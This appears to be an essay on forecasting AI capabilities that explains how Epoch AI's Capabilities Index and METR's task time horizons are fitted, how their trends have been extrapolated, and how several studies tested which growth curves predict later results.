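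A benchmark's slope, α, determines how long it stays useful. Scores rise from 10% to 90% as α(C − D) goes from −2.2 to 2.2, which takes a capability gain of 4.4/α. The frontier in these data rose by 0.55 units a year, so it would take eight years to cross that range on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and two years on one with a slope of 4. Epoch AI likewise notes that benchmarks with steep curves in the ECI saturate quickly, while shallow ones separate models over a wider range.

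After dropping every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a complete table would hold. A standard fitting program chooses all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

The scores alone cannot fix the scale, because α(C − D) stays the same if every C and D rises by the same amount, or if every C and D doubles while every α halves. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, a 2019 common-sense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. This leaves 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed the results very little.

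The ECI instead anchors its scale to two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which it sets 20 points apart. These models score 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper's units, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points.

### Two tests and three models

In a small example of stitching, models P and Q take both an easy and a hard test, and model R takes only the hard one.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
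| P | 73% | 5% |
| Q | 88% | 27% |
| R | not taken | 73% |

The easy test is the anchor, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so a model's capability equals its log-odds on that test, which is 1 for P and 2 for Q. On the hard test, the log-odds are about −3 for P and −1 for Q. They rise by 2 for one extra unit of capability, so the hard test's slope is 2. Q's log-odds of −1 put it half a unit below the hard test's difficulty, which must therefore be 2.5. R's log-odds of +1 put it half a unit above, at 3. The formula gives R an expected score of 95% on the easy test.

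R leads Q by one unit, and Q leads P by one unit. In percentage points, Q leads P by 15 on one test and 22 on the other, and R leads Q by 46 on the hard test.

The example needs two models that took both tests. If Q were the only one, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3 for the hard test would fit Q's 27% equally well, and R would come out at 4 instead of 3. If no model had taken both tests, R could be placed anywhere on the scale.

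If P had scored 10% on the hard test instead of 5%, the slope would fall to about 1.2 and R would rise to about 3.6. R's lead over Q would grow by more than half, even though R's and Q's scores stayed the same. Results near the bottom of a hard test therefore affect the measured distances at the top of the scale. A real fit spreads this risk over many models, but the newest benchmarks have the fewest good scores. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks somewhat for this reason.

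### The trend, and a forecast from September 2024

The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year from 2023 to late 2025 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5. This estimate excludes earlier models because their scores are sparse. Adding back about 100 of those scores lowers the trend to 0.42 a year (0.37 to 0.46). The intervals barely overlap, so the choice of starting year affects the estimate about as much as the noise in the scores does.

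To test the method, Ho and colleagues extended the frontier's trend from the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year's results. They deliberately chose the month when the first reasoning models appeared because it was close to the worst time to make a forecast. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that raised the frontier after that point was a reasoning model. In envelope terms, the successor technology brought a larger gain than the old trend predicted.

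"Slightly" depends on which models define the old trend. GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, a rise of 0.17 a year. A line through those two scores reaches 2.0 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. That gap of about 0.65 is more than a year of progress at the average rate. Ho and colleagues drew a steeper line, presumably because their record starts with weaker models from the first weeks of 2023.

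The test also broke one of the rules for fair retrospective testing. It cut off the trend line at September 2024 but used a capability scale that the researchers had fitted to all their data up to late 2025. Seventeen of the benchmarks, nearly half, came out after August 2024. The distances between older models on the scale therefore depended partly on scores that those models later earned on the new benchmarks, and a forecaster in 2024 could not have known those scores.

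Refitting changes old scores. Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 125.8 on the ECI in a table that ends in December 2025. By late 2026, its score was 122, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. Reasoning models moved much less; o1 went from 142.3 to 142.7. GPT-4's new score is well inside its uncertainty interval of about 115 to 133, but the drop adds about one point a year to any growth rate measured from GPT-4 to the end of 2026.

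A cleaner test would fit the scale using only data available in September 2024, extend the line, and convert the result into expected percentage scores on the benchmarks of the time. Refitting the scale later would not change those scores. But many of those benchmarks have since saturated, and a forecast of 97% that turns out to be 98% gives little information about the trend.

### Looking for a break in the trend

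Ho and colleagues also built a method for detecting accelerations. It fits two connected straight lines to the frontier, chooses the date where they meet, and flags an acceleration if the second slope is more than twice the first.

In simulated data, where the true rate of progress was known, the method usually detected a doubling of that rate within two or three months. Noise in the scores affected the delay far more than the size of the acceleration did, and eight times as much noise made detection take about four times as long. When the simulated rate had not changed, the method still flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. This is probably partly because the method can place the change at any date, and a noisy record often has some point after which the models happened to do well.

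A 38% false-alarm rate limits how much an alarm should change a forecaster's mind. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise the forecaster's probability of one from 50% to only 72%, or from 20% to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that other evidence can then confirm or rule out.

On the real data, the method put the break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 is just under the method's threshold, so it does not count as a detection. With the earlier models included, the ratio is about 1.7 and the break falls in mid-2024. A later analysis by Epoch AI found gains of about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. This is the same result in different units, so it is not separate confirmation. Epoch AI has also found strong evidence of acceleration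 on three of the four metrics it tested, including the ECI.

The fitted bend in April 2024 comes five months before the first reasoning models, the usual explanation for the break. This conflict may not be serious, because two connected lines cannot represent a sudden jump, and a jump in September would pull the fitted bend earlier. Lewis's alternative, that newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, would also produce a bend, and these data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

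### One dimension, chosen tests and uneven weights

The most obvious objection is that capability is not a single number. Ho and colleagues agree, and used one number because it was the simplest thing to try. It works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explains 71% of the variation on average, although it was fitted to those same scores. The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability implied on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. In a separate analysis of nearly the same data, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two numbers account for most of the differences between models. The first is close to general capability, and the second, which Burnham calls "Claudiness", measures strength in coding combined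 with weakness in vision and mathematics.

This makes the frontier depend partly on the mix of tests. If a company concentrates on coding, its models will rise faster on an index with many coding benchmarks than on one with few. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, which helps in forecasting those two fields.

It also weakens the link between the index and useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. All six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An index can rank models correctly and follow a steady trend without showing when a model will be good enough for a particular job.

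The choice of benchmarks is harder to judge. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times after dropping benchmarks at random, and the yearly trend stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the runs. This shows that the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But the whole collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and this test can't detect that bias because every random subset leans the same way.

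They also checked whether developers train their models to do well on the tests they advertise. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score with ten on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but random groupings often produced gaps of that size. With so few benchmarks, the comparison would probably miss a modest effect.

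Using average scores leads to double counting, because the fit treats each benchmark as one result whether it has 16,000 questions or a few dozen. Splitting a benchmark in half and entering both halves would double its influence without adding any questions. Benchmarks that overlap cause a milder version of this problem. The collection includes four mathematics tests, from school word problems to research-level questions, and a skill measured by two tests counts twice. Item response theory, the method that testing agencies use for exams, would avoid the splitting problem by working from individual questions, but many benchmarks publish only totals. Deciding how much weight to give each skill would still be a matter of judgement.

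### The index in late 2026

Extending Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year from o1-mini's 136.6 points in September 2024 gives about 167 for November 2026. By Globaia's figures, the frontier was at 174 that month, about half a year ahead of the trend.

The trend in the original paper is a better test, because Ho and colleagues made their forecast in late 2025, before the outcome was known. They expected a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. Working back along their line gives about 3.35 for November 2026, which is again about 167 on the ECI. The forecast was roughly 7 points too low after a year, and the one remade from September 2024 was also too low. A forecast of no change from GPT-5 would have been 24 points too low.

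The 7-point difference may partly reflect measurement error and changes to the index. Uncertainty intervals for new models are wide. In Epoch AI's December 2025 table, for example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The frontier also consists of record scores, so it tends to favour models whose scores were too high by chance. The index has grown from 38 benchmarks in the paper to more than 50 by Globaia's count, so the late-2025 forecast and the late-2026 result are on slightly different scales.

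Still, a rise of 20 points in the year after Gemini 3 Pro is about 1.4 times the trend. This could be one model that happened to score above the trend or a faster rate of progress, and the most detailed evidence on the question comes from inside one company.

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic first published the AECI, its own index and the one Kaplan used, with Claude Mythos Preview. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes it as Epoch AI's method with Anthropic's internal benchmarks added. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on how the ECI works. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public tests, so the two sets are weakly linked, and AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

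Mythos shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that outside estimates placed the model on trend on the public index, while Anthropic's version, the AECI, placed it well ahead. Anthropic's internal tests may be harder and less saturated, which would make them better measures of the newest models. They may also resemble the work Anthropic trains its models to do. Outsiders cannot check either possibility because the company publishes the AECI only as a plot.

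METR had much better access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on eleven weeks its staff spent working with the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it.

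The interval covers only the noise in one analysis. Other reasonable choices of data and method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier models scored too low, which would make its recent growth look too fast, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the Anthropic figure more accurate.

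The choice of models also changes the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single step up while the rate of progress stayed the same. Adding unreleased internal models makes that explanation much less plausible and moves the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Only Anthropic had those models' scores, so a forecaster using public data would have had reason to be more cautious.

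METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't easily check either claim because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to more complex work.

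Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the latest scores less certain. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, going from 95% to 98% represents the same capability gain as going from 50% to 72%, about half a unit, or nearly a year of progress at the old rate. A few mismarked questions near the top of the scale can therefore look like months of progress or hide months of real progress.

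The competing readings lead to quite different forecasts for the public frontier. If the score of 174 is a single step up and the old rate of 14 points a year resumes, the frontier will reach about 188 by November 2027. If progress runs at 1.4 times that rate, it will reach about 194, and at 1.9 times about 201.

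## Task time horizons

The ECI's unit is arbitrary, whereas METR's time horizon measures capability in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) chose this unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because existing benchmarks could not compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1.

### From human times to a horizon

The test set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program could grade every one. The easiest, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and working out how to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. Rewriting a financial testing tool to run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

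METR turns results on these tasks into a horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.
2. An AI model attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is the level that people reached.
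3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same form as the one Ho and colleagues use for benchmarks:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β close to 1. The formula then reduces to p = h/(h + t). A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks.

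A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the frontier models' horizons. In the 2025 paper, the doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon was about five times shorter but doubled every 213 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affects the growth rate.

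### Why the scale still runs out

The hours a person needs to complete a task suit a long-run trend because an hour means the same thing in 2019 and 2026, and because a longer task always exists. They also predict how often AI models succeed. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of −0.91 between the logarithm of a task's human time and the average success rate on it, while the correlation between two models' results averaged only 0.73.

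Measuring a time horizon requires tasks about as long as the horizon. For a 40-hour horizon, someone has to write many 40-hour tasks, and someone else has to spend a working week on each timed attempt. Kwa and colleagues also expected that realistic tasks of that length would need human graders.

The original tasks ranged in length from about one second to about 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks, and a model would gain about six percentage points each time its horizon doubled. This matches the figure Lewis reported. The horizon is therefore based on an ordinary test score, which cannot exceed 100%.

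The estimate becomes unreliable well before the score reaches 100%. Suppose a set contains 31 eight-hour tasks, β is 1, and we ignore all shorter tasks. A model has a horizon of 17 hours if it solves 21 of the 31 tasks, 33 hours if it solves 25, and 75 hours if it solves 28. Solving seven more tasks, some of which might contain errors, therefore raises the estimated horizon by more than two doublings.

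### Two versions of the task set

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task set with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but by its own comparison the switch explains only a small part of the changes below.

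| Model | Old set (minutes) | New set (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The new task set gives weak models shorter horizons and strong models longer ones, so the trend is steeper. METR fitted both trends to largely the same models, but its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises estimated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

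The 131-day figure lies just inside the old estimate's 95% interval, which began at 129 days. METR notes that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the old and new sets have most of their tasks in common. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them.

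METR joined the two versions much as one would stitch two benchmarks onto one scale, but more crudely. It did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its trend since 2019 combines their old horizons with the new horizons of later models. The doubling time came out at 196 days, the same as before, partly because the first three points are the same in both trends. If METR had lowered them as the new set lowered GPT-4's horizon, the long-run doubling time would have been somewhat shorter too.

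At the time, some readers cared more about the recent growth rate than the long-run trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold under the long-run trend of doubling every seven months. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

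### Beyond 16 hours

The larger task set was adequate for measuring frontier models for only a few months. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published on 20 February, had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

In its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR added much longer tasks and put the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate time horizons grow tenfold a year, so the slowdown that the LessWrong post expected had not yet come.

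A faster doubling time brings the forecast date much closer. The 2025 paper gave an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.5's level in November 2025, it would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues had also extended the 2024–2025 trend alone, which put half of the probability in 2027 and early 2028, but they had much less confidence in that trend because it rested on six models.

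The November update also included tasks that a program cannot grade. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks with checkable answers, so a time horizon based on such tasks may rise faster than models' ability at other work.

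Kwa and colleagues had looked for this gap in 2025. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear success criteria or a need to coordinate in real time, and found that each extra point cut the success rate by about eight percentage points. Messy and tidy tasks improved at about the same pace, so the gap affected the horizon's level but not its growth rate. But no task scored above 8 out of 16, and writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

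Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the growth differs too, using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from the same models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. The two ratios are less certain than they look, because Naam compares the companies' data with horizons converted from ECI scores, not with horizons METR measured. Still, a constant conversion error would not explain why the gap widened.

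### The sigmoid whose turning point had passed

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged the exponential trend. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models and found that it was steepest on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper, so on this curve growth was already slowing.

At that point the curve is halfway to its ceiling. METR's horizon was 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released that August, so the fitted ceiling must have been around three and a half hours.

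Ge and colleagues reported an average squared error of 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They also said that the comparison was unfair, because they had minimised errors in minutes and METR had minimised errors in the logarithm. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest models. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, so a curve that gave it three minutes would be 90 times too high but would add only 9 to the total squared error. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% would add about 300. The S-curve therefore follows the last few points closely, and those points cannot determine its ceiling.

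METR rejects a logistic fit because its ceiling is unstable and because METR has seen no sign of growth slowing. In the 2025 paper, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. Kwa and colleagues still expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point if AI ever matches experts on every task, because its horizon would then be infinite.

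Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten put the Pennsylvania paper first in a list of S-curves that people had drawn too early. The next model released after the analysis, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling implied by the fitted curve. Seven weeks before the paper came out, METR had published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, also above that ceiling, but the model isn't among the paper's 15. The interval for that estimate extended down to 110 minutes, so one could still have defended the curve in early February.

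The S-curve failed, but the seven-month doubling trend was also inaccurate. Extrapolated from Opus 4.5, it would have reached only about 6.4 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, roughly half of what METR measured.

Ge and colleagues also built a more careful model, which Alexander's account leaves out. It treats the horizon as a product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The first turned in November 2024, and they projected that the second would turn in June 2026. In this model, a new technology multiplies the effect of the old one instead of replacing it, as it would in an envelope curve. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps climbing until the last one turns and then flattens, so growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs arrive.

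This forecast stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. A doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November counts against it. But the model allows for another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and outsiders can't easily tell whether one has happened inside the companies. Ge and colleagues presented the model as a plausible alternative rather than a rebuttal of METR.

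Alexander suggests that forecasters who don't understand what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, the AI trend would last about another seven years, and the chance that it ends within two years would be 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The result depends heavily on the start date. If we count from the first reasoning models, the trend is 18 months old and the chance is 1 − 1.5/3.5, or 57%.

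### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year would be 24 hours (median), with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, so Cotra had already allowed for a possible acceleration.

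The table shows how much that allowance depended on which of METR's trends one extended. Each row starts from Opus 4.5's original figure of 4.8 hours in November 2025.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023, old set | 165 days | 26 hours |
| Since 2023, new set | 131 days | 41 hours |
| Since 2024, old set | 109 days | 62 hours |
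| Since 2024, new set | 89 days | 112 hours |

Five weeks after the forecast, METR published the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6. Even the slowest trend in the table, extrapolated from that figure, would reach about 38 hours by December. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12 hours literally because the interval was so wide, but found the raw results more persuasive. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. In early March, Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured. A 3.6-month doubling time starting from Opus 4.5 gives about 60 hours, which is between the two forecasts but well above the 80th percentile of the first.

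Cotra also doubted that the metric would still make sense at that length. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but they can split a month-long software project, and projects of several person-years nearly always get split. METR already excludes obvious bundles by counting 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If most month-long projects are really bundles of shorter tasks, there are few true month-long tasks to put in the set. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then be able to work on projects of any size by splitting them up. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need.

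### Whether the fit creates the straight line

In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, criticized the metric partly because it relied on few tasks. During 2025 the frontier horizon rose from about one hour to about four, and only 14 tasks fell in that range. Published descriptions showed that most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, so a company that trained its models on such problems would lengthen their horizons, whether it meant to or not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of the six lasting two to four. The curve fitted to its results gave a horizon of 59 minutes.

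One of the 2025 paper's authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons people read too much into the plot. METR keeps the contents of most tasks private, and the new set has more long tasks. But companies want their models to be good at software and machine learning anyway, and tasks in those fields cannot show how well models do in others.

The post's other criticism was that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic curve. As evidence, the post recovered the trend from each model's overall score, without data on which tasks the model had solved.

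A METR employee answered that the type of curve doesn't matter, and showed that a quite different curve also gives exponential growth. Another commenter estimated the horizons without assuming any overall curve and got a similar trend with wider intervals. The employee explained that METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' scores rise at a roughly steady rate. The post's author largely accepted this and suggested that the trend could have broken if scores had stopped rising for some months.

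That answer rebuts the charge of tautology, since scores could have stalled and didn't. But it doesn't weaken the post's evidence, because the horizon adds little information to the overall score. By one commenter's figures, o3 scored 66% on METR's tasks and had a horizon of 94 minutes, GPT-5 scored 70% and had a horizon of 138 minutes, and Opus 4.5 scored 75% and had a horizon of 289 minutes.

Equal multiples of task time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, and that the relationship is close to linear elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both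 are tenfold increases. METR's frontier time horizon crossed most of the easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024. If Fithian is right, part of the growth in that period required little gain in ability, and each doubling since then has required more.

The human completion times are uncertain too, but METR's method treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

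An error in the growth rate affects a forecast more than an error in the level of the horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving every horizon would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would affect the growth rate, because only METR has the necessary data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true horizon has been growing faster than the plot shows.

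## Which AI metrics have predicted later results

A growth rate that fits past results can fail to predict the next model's, so the useful way to compare metrics is by how well they predicted results that nobody had yet seen. Evidence on this is scarce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The existing studies also differ in which choices they fixed before looking at the later data.

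### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which kind of curve best predicts four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each metric, it fitted every curve to the data up to a cutoff date, predicted the later results, then added one more data point and repeated this. The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, so it fitted every curve to at least four or five points.

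The eight candidates were:

- a single straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
- a straight line with at most one bend, at a date that the data determine
- five curves that grow faster and faster: a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola

Epoch AI constrained the last five so they could not bend downwards, and did not include an S-curve. The test could therefore distinguish steady from accelerating progress, but only the line with a bend could have matched a metric that was starting to level off.

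Epoch AI measured forecast errors over five distances, from the next data point to all results within 12 months, and used the error six months ahead as its main measure. Its conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data. One used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another drew a line between successive records so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

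On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the two separate lines predicted best. On these metrics, reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, the single line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not targeted WeirdML's setting, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three metrics mostly measure programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a real change.

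Epoch AI then removed data points, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether a different curve would perform best. On each of the three metrics, several of the accelerating curves performed nearly as well as the separate lines. The test is therefore much better evidence that progress sped up than evidence for any particular rate.

The number of windows also overstates the evidence. The ECI test covers less than two years, so it includes fewer than four separate half-years, and the arrival of reasoning models affects all four metrics at about the same time. Epoch AI also took the ECI scores from its current archive, so benchmarks released after a cutoff had already helped set the scale.

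### Why the winning curve was not a forecast

To draw separate lines, a forecaster has to know that reasoning models will exist. There were none in June 2024, the date of the first ECI cutoff, so nobody could have drawn the second line. Forecasters could have sorted the models of the time by size, developer or whether they accepted images, but they had no way to know that reasoning models would become the most important category.

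Epoch AI's sorting rule also depends on hindsight. Its September 2026 update counts every model up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. Nobody could have written the list of exceptions or chosen the cutoff date beforehand. The rule misclassifies GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, but this doesn't affect the frontier because GPT-4.1 never held the record.

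Estimating the date of the change from the data avoids this problem, but the result depends on the metric. The ECI's trend changed in April 2024, while Epoch AI estimates that the time horizon's growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. The first reasoning models came out between the two dates.

Once reasoning models existed, a forecaster could have used the split without hindsight. The table gives a rough check of two forecasts, using Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. One extends a line through the reasoning models that set records, and the other extends a line through every record since GPT-4.

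| Forecast made in | Forecast for | Reasoning models only | All records | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | June 2025 | 153.7 | 140.8 | 147.5 |
| June 2025 | June 2026 | 162.6 | 157.5 | 162.5 |

In December 2024, o1-mini and o1 were the only reasoning models that had set records, and a line through their scores rises by 23 points a year. Six months later that line would have been 6 points too high and the single line 7 points too low, so knowing to extrapolate reasoning models separately would hardly have helped. By June 2025 reasoning models had set five records, and a line through them predicted the record a year later almost exactly. Some of that accuracy is luck, since five records leave the slope uncertain, and the scale again reflects later results.

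The September update also included a real forecast of 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. The actual frontier value was 174, just below the top of that interval.

### Dates, compute and ratings as predictors

An index helps forecast a particular benchmark only if its value can be converted into a score on that benchmark. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Two fit an S-curve directly to scores as a function of training compute or release date. The other four first use compute or date to predict a general measure of ability, then convert that measure into a score.

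The two measures of ability tested were the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores. The first principal component is the single number that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. Earlier research had found that it captured about 80% of those differences.

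The test used 38 models from a public leaderboard of open models and six benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four equal groups. They tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. When they calculated the principal component, they left out the benchmark they were predicting and used only data from before the test period. This is stricter than Epoch AI's test, which used an index that already included later scores.

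The table shows the typical error in percentage points for models at the frontier.

| Measure of ability in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

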